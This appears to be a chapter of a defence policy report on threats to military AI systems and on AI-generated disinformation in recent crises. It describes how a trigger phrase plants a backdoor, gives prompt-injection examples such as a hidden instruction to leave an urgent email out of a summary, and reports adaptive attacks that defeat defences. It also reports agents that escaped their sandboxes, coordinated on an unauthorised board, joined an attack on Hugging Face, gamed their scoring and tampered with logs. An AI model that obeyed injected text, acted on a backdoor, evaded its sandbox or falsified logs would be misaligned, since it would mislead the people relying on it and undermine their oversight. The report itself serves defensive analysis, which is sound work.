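An adversary can deliberately cause a model to lose a caveat or overlook a report, errors that can also happen by accident. The adversary can corrupt the model's training text, hide instructions in the documents it processes, alter its files, or break into the computers and databases around it. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, concludes from interviews, a workshop and scenarios that these threats differ from existing cyber risks in their consequences, not in kind. She argues that interference with a system commanders depend on affects what an alliance can see and decide under pressure. She also warns that complex AI systems make it harder to tell foreign interference from an ordinary malfunction.

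### Poisoned training data

Developers train large models partly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. To plant a backdoor, an attacker publishes documents in which a chosen phrase, the trigger, always comes before the behaviour the attacker wants. The model learns this pattern during training but behaves normally until the trigger appears in a prompt. A buyer who does not know the phrase can therefore run thousands of tests without finding anything wrong.

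*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests the earlier assumption among researchers that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which is impractical for a large model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger and random gibberish.

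A hundred documents were too few, but 250 made models of every size tested produce gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which contained about 260 billion words and word fragments. An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to control 0.1% of that text.

The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during training. It is also one of the least dangerous outputs a poisoned briefing system could produce, since any officer would notice it. Smaller experiments produced more targeted behaviour. One model switched from English to German after the trigger. Two others, poisoned during fine-tuning (a later and much smaller round of training), complied with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. In the fine-tuning experiments too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far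 more than their share of the data, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

None of this shows that 250 web pages could make a leading model play down one country's troop movements. Leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and the study did not try to teach a model anything that complicated. Souly and colleagues also did not check whether their backdoors would survive commercial models' safety training, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Fine-tuning may be the more realistic danger for a defence ministry, which might train a model on a few thousand of its own exercise reports. An attacker would need access to those reports, for instance through a contractor, but little or no training would follow to weaken the effect.

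### Instructions hidden in documents

An attacker who cannot access the training data can still influence the model's answers through the documents it is given. The ministry's instructions, the officer's question and the retrieved documents are all combined in a single prompt, so a sentence in a captured document can affect the answer in the same way as a sentence from the ministry.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. A recruiter uses an AI model to score job applications, and an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. A foreign intelligence service could hide a similar line in a press release, or in a message it expects an enemy to intercept.

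Indirect prompt injections occasionally work on leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the model did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

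In one scenario that closely resembles the work of an intelligence staff, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains a hidden instruction to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack succeeds, the user gets a summary with nothing visibly wrong.

The competition's success rates are a poor guide to how often real attacks would succeed. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, which a foreign intelligence service usually could not, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, a real attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 140 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. In the competition, successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, with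 no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against someone who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's safeguards. The original tests of most of these defences had found that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues repeatedly adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, a trained attacking model or human volunteers, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

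Two of the defences mark or repeat parts of the prompt to show the model which instructions to follow. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injected instructions, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Separate programs that screen documents for attacks mostly failed too, although one, PIGuard, limited the success rate to 71%. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

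*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The average success rate across defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. These rates are not directly comparable, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones only 40, which the researchers had picked as vulnerable.

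Newer models resist these attacks much better. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), by autumn 2026 attacks that people had written for the competition's platform worked less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The Google DeepMind researchers therefore built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents that shared notes and copied one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents had up to 320 tries to make a model do something harmless but irrelevant, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutoring session. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every try.

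| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 tries | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Strongest attacker, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

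Gemini 4 Argon seemed almost invulnerable to attacking agents until those agents also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. A ministry that tests its system only once, using last year's model as the attacker, could badly overestimate its security.

Kurakin and colleagues tested only Google's models and models whose weights anyone can download, so their results do not cover Claude or OpenAI's models. They also switched off the extra defences that Gemini has in commercial use. In a separate test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on, agents running on a weaker model got past them in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. A harmless goal may also be easier to get past a model than a harmful one, because nothing about it looks suspicious. The risk remains for intelligence work, where leaving one report out of a summary also looks harmless.

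The agents learned how close each attempt had come to succeeding, which a foreign intelligence service could not learn from a model on a secret network. But if the military uses a commercial model, the intelligence service can practise on the public version.

### Whether anyone can remove the flaw

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved it by making the database treat form input only as data. A language model has no equivalent safeguard because it processes both instructions and data as text to continue. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises organisations to limit the likelihood and damage of an attack, and to reconsider using a language model if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

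This is hard to reconcile with Kunertova's view that military AI brings no new kind of vulnerability. Tricking a trusted program into misusing its authority is an old form of attack, but engineers could usually repair the program once they had found the fault. With AI, if David C is right, they can only make the fault rarer. The Google results are consistent with that. Resistance to the strongest attacker rose from 1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 66% for Gemini 4 Argon, but the newer model was still vulnerable in about a third of the scenarios.

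### Altering the model or its updates

A model's weights, the numbers produced by training, are stored in files. Someone who can write to those files can replace them with a version that has been trained further, and the change may not be obvious. In the poisoning study, the fine-tuned Llama model with a backdoor performed about as well on standard tests of ability as one without. An attacker who cannot get into the ministry's computers might get into the supplier's and alter the next update. An attacker who steals the weights without changing them can use the copy to practise prompt injections in private.

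Suppliers also change their models legitimately, and a government has to trust those changes too. This became an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

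Anthropic regards the designation as retaliation for its stance. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

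The argument about influence is technically sound, but it applies to more companies than Anthropic. Every supplier, including those whose models the Pentagon still uses, decides what its model learns and what each update changes. Even a company on excellent terms with the government can have a disloyal employee or an intruder. A ministry can reduce the risk from any supplier by running a fixed copy of the model on its own machines, repeating its tests on every update and keeping the previous version. None of these steps would reveal a backdoor that was already in the model on delivery.

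### Breaking into the surrounding systems

An intruder may find it easier to attack the systems around the model than the model itself. With a stolen password, they could edit the files it searches, change its standing instructions or alter its summary before it reaches the officer. Kunertova considers people the most vulnerable part of an AI system, because attackers already use phishing emails and similar deceptions against them. An adversary could also blind a sensor or cut a data link, leaving the model to summarise incomplete data.

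In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two investigators from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research then worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to be isolated in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

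In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents worked out a universal way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, sometimes tampering with logs.

The incident shows that sandboxes can be connected even when the people who built them think they are separate. It also raises a problem with relying on logs, which are trustworthy only if the monitored system cannot change them. It is not evidence that a model asked only to summarise cables would attack its own network, because these agents had hacking tools and a task that called for hacking.

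### Isolation and signatures

Hardening a system means reducing both the ways an attacker can get in and the harm they can do once inside. The most familiar measure is to isolate the network from the internet, which stops outsiders from sending commands directly to the model and makes it much harder to extract secrets or deliver a false update.

Isolating the system does not protect against poisoned text that the model learned before it was installed. It also does not keep out planted content, because an intelligence staff's job is to bring in outside information, including press reports, web pages, intercepted messages and allies' assessments, any of which may contain a lie or a hidden instruction.

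Digital signatures protect material sent between people and machines. The sender's software combines a short fingerprint of a file with a secret key to produce a signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. If even one character of the file changes, the check fails. Signatures would expose an intruder who changed "eight launchers" to "eighty" in a report, and a ministry can also use them on model files and updates. But a signature shows only who vouched for a file and that nobody has changed it since. The file's contents can still be wrong, and the outdated entry for the Minab school could have carried a valid signature.

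Signatures also depend on mathematics that attackers cannot undo, and recent discoveries have weakened some of the mathematics that protects the internet. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. They named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies had expected to move their own systems to those standards several years from now, but they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

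The US government had referred to the discoveries three days earlier, in two notices that differ in tone. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) quotes one in which the National Security Agency (NSA), writing alone, called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The two notices are compatible if few attackers can exploit the weaknesses yet but secret networks must stay secure for many years.

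The risk to a military AI system depends largely on whether the weak algorithms include any that it uses for signatures, which the companies have not disclosed. An adversary who could forge signatures could get a false cable or a doctored model update past the check meant to detect it. The adversary could also forge a document that seemed to be years old, so a ministry that moves to the new standards would have to sign its archives again, ideally after comparing them with copies held elsewhere.

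### Limiting what a hijacked model can do

If nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from working, the next best defence is to limit the damage they can do. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model reading a stranger's email would then be unable to do anything the stranger may not do. It might still misread the email, but it could not forward a secret file or delete a record.

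Such limits can hold against adaptive attackers because ordinary software enforces them, whatever the model writes. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system with a mathematically proven limit on what untrusted text can authorise. In 12 attempts, adaptive attackers never got it to authorise an action. The system's defence of the text itself was weaker, stopping 94% of fixed attacks and somewhat fewer adaptive ones. The attacks that got through changed the task or the format, for example by making the model write a haiku.

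Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) separate instructions from data by using two models in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which David C cites as an early example of protection through design. One model plans the work from the user's request and never reads outside documents, while the other reads the documents but cannot use any tools. A hidden instruction then cannot change which actions the system takes, but it can still make the second model summarise a document wrongly. They acknowledge that this weakness is serious in a system whose only product is text.

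A staff could contain that damage by having the model process each document separately and ordinary software collect the results in fixed fields, such as date, place and number of launchers. A hidden instruction might falsify the entry for its own document, but it could not make the model leave out another report, as the marketing email did in the competition. However, fixed fields lose much of what a good analyst would notice, and the informant's "perhaps" would be lost unless someone had included a field for doubt.

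Marking outside text as data requires fewer resources, and David C lists it among the ways to make attacks harder, though Nasr and colleagues' results suggest a determined attacker will get past it with some extra work. David C is more sceptical of filters that look for known wording, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

### Testing, logs and a fallback

A ministry can find out which of these measures work on its own system through hostile testing, or red-teaming. The testers need to know how the defences operate, to attack the complete system and to repeat the tests when a stronger attacking model appears. Even then, as Nasr and colleagues point out, a test that finds no weakness does not prove that a defence is sound. In January 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced the results of one such exercise, in which more than 200 clinicians and health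 analysts examined models for summarising medical notes and answering medical questions. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. These findings are useful for deciding what to fix, but their number does not measure how often the models fail.

Logging can reveal an attack early and lets investigators reconstruct it afterwards, though it does not prevent one. David C suggests recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs. Attackers usually have to refine their methods, and their failed attempts leave traces, although an attacker who has rehearsed on a public copy of the model will leave fewer. In an intelligence system, complete logs would also contain the secrets of every file the model had read, so they would need as much protection as the files.

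The remaining measure is to stay able to work without AI. Kunertova recommends that NATO maintain "rehearsed secondary systems" for passing on information and diversify its early-warning systems. A fallback helps with any of these attacks once somebody has noticed the attack, and it would also help in a dispute with a supplier like the one over Claude.

Rehearsing work without the model matters as much as the system itself, because officers who have not compiled a summary from raw reports for a year will do it slowly and badly. Commanders could switch the model off without warning during an exercise to see how the staff cope. They could later give the model the same files and compare its summary with the staff's to see what each left out.

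### Guidance and legislation

Official guidance already recommends most of these measures. The NSA published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with CISA, the US civilian cyber-security agency, and partners including the NCSC. It recommends checking model files with digital signatures, keeping the weights in closely protected storage, logging inputs and outputs, and fully re-evaluating an updated model before using it. *AI Data Security* (2025), from many of the same agencies, recommends tracking where training data came from and signing it with quantum-resistant signatures, which has become more urgent since December. The Pentagon's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts the department's usual approval process for computer systems to cover AI.

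Congress has made some of this work compulsory. The defence authorisation act for 2024 required the Pentagon to develop a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, for the large AI models it was adopting. Section 1512 of the 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days to produce a department-wide policy on AI security covering threats including model tampering, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks. Section 1513 requires a security framework for companies that supply AI to the Pentagon, which must address data poisoning among other risks.

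Neither section sets a maximum success rate for attacks. A single figure would be hard to write into law, since Gemini 4 Argon's resistance ranged from 66% to 100% depending on the attacker and the number of tries. But without a limit, a system that stops 99% of last year's attacks might satisfy a policy that requires protection against prompt injection and still fail against a current attacker. The Pentagon could partly address this through its contracts by requiring suppliers to report how their complete system performs against a current adaptive attacker with a stated number of tries, and to repeat the test with every update.

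## Observed crises: AI-generated falsehoods and the defences against them

An adversary who cannot break into a military AI system can still publish a lie where the system or a leader is likely to find it. Governments, fact-checkers and reporters have documented many such lies in recent crises. A lie matters for strategic decisions only if it reached someone with a say over the use of force and changed what that person did.

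### A nuclear threat over a fake story, 2016

The best-documented case of a deceived decision-maker predates generative AI. In December 2016 a website called AWDNews invented a threat by Israel's defence minister to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent ground troops to Syria. Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, believed it and tweeted on 23 December that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too", according to The Daily Star's *Duped by fake news, Pakistan minister makes nuke threat to Israel*. The next day Israel's defence ministry publicly replied that the statement "was never said", according to TRT World's *Pakistani defence minister falls victim to fake news*.

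The fake story was poorly made. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear dangers, points out that it named the wrong man as Israel's defence minister, an error anyone could have checked quickly. The story changed what a minister of nuclear-armed Pakistan said in public, but there is no sign that it changed what the country's forces did.

### A surrender video, 2022

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Ukrainian news broadcast showed a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his troops to lay down their weapons. A deepfake uses AI to show a real person doing something they did not do. Hackers had broken into the broadcast, according to the *Russian War Report* (2022) from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab).

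The deepfake of Zelensky asking Ukrainians to surrender was aimed at soldiers and the public, since his own government knew the truth, and there are no reports of a unit surrendering because of it. The fake was crude, with the president's head on what Fortune (2022) called a "pale, motionless body". ProPakistani reports that Ukraine's government had also warned people earlier that month to expect such a video. Zelensky responded the same day in his own video, which the defence ministry posted and International Business Times' *Deepfake Video Shows Zelensky Asking Ukrainians To Surrender To Russia* reproduces.

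John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital threats, told Fortune that the fake failed because it was unconvincing and Zelensky could reply quickly. He warned that later fakes might be better made. Governments can no longer count on fakes being poorly made, but they can still warn people in advance and make sure a leader can get on camera quickly. An attacker who cut the leader's communications while releasing a fake would prevent a quick reply.

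### Fakes among recycled footage, May 2025

When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, false claims spread on both sides. One post saying that the port of Karachi had been destroyed got 2 million views in a week, according to ISD, a research organisation that tracks extremism and disinformation. A deepfake showed the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting that India had shot down two JF-17 fighters. According to The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict*, the video reached prime-time television debates before anyone debunked it. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found that two Indian newspapers had published stories based on the video and later removed them.

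Most of the falsehoods were spread without AI. BOOM, another Indian fact-checking site, reports that 64.4% of its fact-checks dealt with old or unrelated material and only 13 fact-checks involved AI. The figures cover only what BOOM chose to check and managed to expose, so they could miss the best AI fakes. But CSOH's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025) also describes people passing off video-game footage as evidence, and major Indian channels broadcasting unverified claims as breaking news.

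None of these reports traces a military decision to a false claim. Pakistan's commanders could count their own aircraft, so the fake spokesman was unlikely to fool them. India's leaders were more vulnerable because they had to judge Pakistan's losses from outside, and the spokesman's apparent admission was what they would have hoped to find.

### A false secretary of state, 2025

In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov and used AI to imitate the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. According to a State Department cable of 3 July, quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and left voicemails for at least two of the five.

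Unlike the videos, this attempt went straight to decision-makers' phones. According to KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*, the department thought the impostor was probably after information or access to accounts. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's version of the same Reuters story adds that the department saw no direct cyber threat to itself, but warned that anything a target had shared with others could leak if the target's account was compromised. It is unclear from the published parts of the cable whether any minister believed the messages. A caller with a different aim could use the same method during a crisis to tell an ally that American forces would, or would not, come to its defence.

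### False satellite pictures in the 2026 Iran war

Soon after the war began, the Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite pictures that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after its destruction. Taipei Times (2026) reported that researchers had found the "after" picture to be an AI-altered Google Earth view of a base in Bahrain. The German broadcaster DW matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image of 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. In the "after" picture, buildings changed shape and the debris formed repeating patterns. AAP FactCheck's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* adds that the picture carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output.

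The fake was harder to dismiss because it was close to the truth. An analyst who looked for other reports of an attack would have found real ones. AAP FactCheck notes that two Iranian missiles did reportedly hit the base in Qatar, and that genuine satellite images showed damage to the base in Bahrain, including the white dome visible in the fake.

Dawn describes a later fake that seemed to show American and Israeli jets bombing an aircraft painted on the ground as a decoy. It had gibberish where the coordinates should have been. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* reports that a false picture of a destroyed American base in Kuwait, which people shared in April, also carried Google's watermark. Tuquero (2026) reports for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that some of the AI imagery in this war came through channels linked to the Iranian state.

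Genuine pictures were also scarce. Planet Labs, the largest commercial satellite-imaging company, held back high-resolution pictures of the Middle East for two weeks, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site citing The Economist. The Decoder reports that critics worried such restrictions made it easier for fakes to spread unchecked. American commanders had their own satellites and people at the bases, so a fake picture in a newspaper was unlikely to mislead them. A smaller state deciding whether to let American forces keep using its airfields might have depended on commercial pictures, which would have made it easier to deceive.

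### Evidence of an effect on decisions

| Event | Whom it reached | Known effect on a state's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Invented Israeli threat, 2016 | Pakistan's defence minister | A public nuclear threat, with no known military step |
| Zelensky surrender video, 2022 | Soldiers and the public | None, beyond the official denial |
| India-Pakistan fakes, 2025 | National television and newspapers | None known |
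| Rubio impersonation, 2025 | At least five officials, including three foreign ministers | None known, beyond a warning to embassies |
| Iran war satellite fakes, 2026 | Social media users worldwide | None known |

Only the oldest of these falsehoods visibly changed what a senior official did, and it involved no AI. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo did set off US military planning, but according to the press account, the report came from the military's own use of AI, not from an adversary's fake.

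The lack of known effects is weak evidence that fakes are harmless. Governments rarely publish what a leader saw before a decision, and a leader who believed a fake has reason to keep quiet about it. Fact-checkers can list only the fakes they catch. Even with full records, historians would struggle to isolate the effect of one fake picture, because a decision to raise an alert usually has several causes. A government could study the question privately by checking how many falsehoods exposed later had appeared in its leaders' briefings, and how long they stayed there.

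### How a lie becomes an ordinary source

A falsehood on the open web can enter an AI synthesis without any intrusion, because a model that can search the web, like those on GenAI.mil, retrieves false pages the same way it retrieves true ones. The false page does not need to contain hidden instructions, as in prompt injection, or to have been in the model's training data, as in data poisoning.

The risk is greatest in data voids, subjects on which little reliable material exists. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, found or created 56 data voids and published one web page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about these subjects in a sceptical, excited or neutral tone.

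The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited a planted page carried any warning about it. A sceptical question gave slight protection, and the researchers could rule out that tone or choice of model halved the attacker's odds of success. Whether search engines had indexed the website made more difference, and the success rate on indexed sites was 42.3%. If the three levels of visibility in the experiment were equally common, the rate for new sites that search engines had to discover unaided would have been about 8%. The need for an indexed site would stop few governments, because they can afford an established website.

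The 31% measures how often a page appeared, and an answer can cite a page while doubting it. The questions also contained the attacker's chosen terms, because Guerra and colleagues assumed that someone had already prompted the user to look them up. In a military case, an adversary might invent a code name for an operation, mention it on a call it expects to be intercepted, and wait for a staff officer to search for it. The first hours of a crisis are also a natural data void, since many people search for news before many reliable reports exist.

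AI systems can repeat falsehoods even when nobody targets those systems. Lawfare describes how stories from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, pass through so many minor outlets that AI systems pick them up and repeat them.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers disagree about whether Russia is deliberately exploiting this weakness. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It published roughly 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had fewer than a thousand visitors a month. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), who work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network's real audience was chatbots.

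Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own test in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found little evidence of such "grooming". They blamed gaps in reliable coverage.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in 3 styles | 13 prompts, each entered 8 times per chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
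| Answers that linked to the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

The two teams found similar shares of answers with Pravda links, so the dispute is mostly about the 33% and 5% figures. Part of that gap comes from NewsGuard's study design. According to NewsGuard's report in the AI Incident Database, one of its three question styles imitated a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues object to both choices and to the lack of a published list of questions.

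These objections do not explain the whole gap. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim as fact, although the question's only trick was its false premise. Timing may also matter, because Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its findings. By then companies had had time to react, and the publicity had led to corrections online where there had been none. The study's 416 answers also came from only 13 prompts, too few to represent Russian propaganda as a whole.

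Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would produce Pravda links in answers to all kinds of question, but the 34 links they found came almost entirely from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. A data void would explain this pattern, but deliberate seeding would explain it equally well, because a propagandist gains most by writing about subjects that nobody else covers. The researchers accept that people can create voids artificially. The motive makes little difference to a planner, since in both cases the model finds a false page and no good one, but it does affect the remedy. Blocking known Pravda sites works only until the network opens new ones, while reliable reporting on neglected subjects protects against both Pravda and other sources of falsehoods.

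Neither test could show whether models had been trained on the network's content. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that by November 2025 Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, contained about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages, up from 37 a year earlier. Models do not necessarily learn the content of archived pages. An older Meta model could complete a Russian state media article about biological laboratories almost word for word, but reproduced nothing from a different Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

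### Deceiving an enemy's AI

Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, two US Army officers writing for the Modern War Institute, argue that commanders who can no longer hide their forces from drones and satellites should shape how the enemy, and now the enemy's AI, interprets what it sees. They suggest feeding the AI "accurate if misleading" data, flooding it with false signals, or confronting it with situations unlike those it was trained on until the enemy stops trusting it.

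Their main example is from 1944. The Allies could not hide the army gathering in southern England, so they persuaded the Germans that it would land near Calais instead of in Normandy. They built fake headquarters, simulated radio traffic and fed reports through double agents. They also gave General George Patton command of an invented army, because the Germans expected him to lead the main attack. German commanders held their reserves near Calais even after the Normandy landings began. The plan worked because it confirmed what the Germans already believed, and Jervis thought leaders generally misread evidence in this way.

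An AI synthesis could have made this worse. Radio intercepts, aerial photographs and agents' reports all pointed to Calais, and a model that merged them would have shown agreement between three kinds of source, although the Allies controlled all three. A well-designed model might also have helped by comparing the reports with what the Allies would want the Germans to see. Askew and Salinas offer history and argument but do not test an AI system.

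*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China's military is preparing for the same contest by training troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed junk data into an opponent's systems, and to notice when their own machines are wrong. A 2019 essay in War on the Rocks suggested that deception might turn out to be AI's most important military use. The Chinese training concerns the battlefield, but a false count of vehicles near a border can end up in an assessment of whether the enemy intends to attack.

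### Detection tools

A staff could try to filter out fakes by examining the files. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 271 real videos of people speaking in public and 2,420 fake ones, which they made with seven recent video generators. In about 232 sessions, mostly with students, people watched silent five-second clips. They correctly identified 52.6% of the new fakes and 76.0% of the real videos.

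That is slightly better than guessing. At these rates, viewers are only 1.6 times as likely to call a real video real as they are to call a fake one real (76.0/47.4). If half of all videos were genuine, one that a viewer called real would have about a 62% chance of being genuine. Viewers called one generator's videos fake 25.2% of the time and real videos fake 24.0% of the time, so they could not tell the two apart. Sound or longer clips, which the experiment excluded, might help, as might knowing the speaker.

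Software did no better on the whole. The usual measure is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real video, so guessing scores 50%. Two leading detectors scored over 92% on an older collection, but 49.8% and 63.1% on the new one. The best of the nine detectors scored 69.7%.

The effect of retraining depended on the generator used. When Shykula and colleagues retrained one detector on clips from a single new generator, its average score rose from 76.0% to 82.3% with one generator, barely changed with another, and fell to 72.3% with a third. A defence ministry would not know in advance which generator an adversary would use.

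Commercial detectors of still images vary even more. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 79 fake and 21 real images, chosen to be difficult. The best caught 99% of the fakes and the worst caught 25%. General-purpose models that were simply asked for a verdict did worse than the best commercial tools, with Gemini catching 52% and Claude Opus 4.8 catching 35%. If an officer asks the briefing model whether a picture is real, a yes is therefore weak evidence. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites similar results for fakes shared on social media in 2024, on which no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy.

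The rate of false alarms matters as much here as it does for missile warnings. The detector that caught 99% of the fakes also labelled 3 of the 21 real images as fake. If a staff used it to screen 1,000 pictures, 10 of them fake, it would flag about 10 fakes and 141 genuine pictures, so about 7% of its alarms would be correct. Three other detectors raised no false alarms, but 21 images are too few to show much. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 13% would still have a one-in-twenty chance of raising none. None of the test's eight categories covered satellite pictures.

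Watermarks worked better in the Iran war, where fact-checkers found Google's watermark in several fakes. Watermarks help only if the forger used a generator that adds them, and a state that runs its own copy of an open model can leave them out.

Detectors would also have passed as authentic most of the false material from the India-Pakistan fighting, because it was real footage with false captions, such as a video of an air raid in another country.

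### What provenance can prove

Provenance standards instead try to establish what is genuine. The main one comes from C2PA, an industry coalition. A camera or editing program that follows it attaches a digitally signed record to the file. This record can show who made the file, when, and what changes the software logged. A dated record would expose recycled footage, which detectors cannot do.

As Deshmukh and colleagues point out, the scheme depends on voluntary adoption and does nothing about the huge amount of unmarked material already circulating. Many social media platforms also strip these records from uploaded files. A missing record is therefore poor evidence of forgery, and a staff that accepted only signed material would discard most of what witnesses film.

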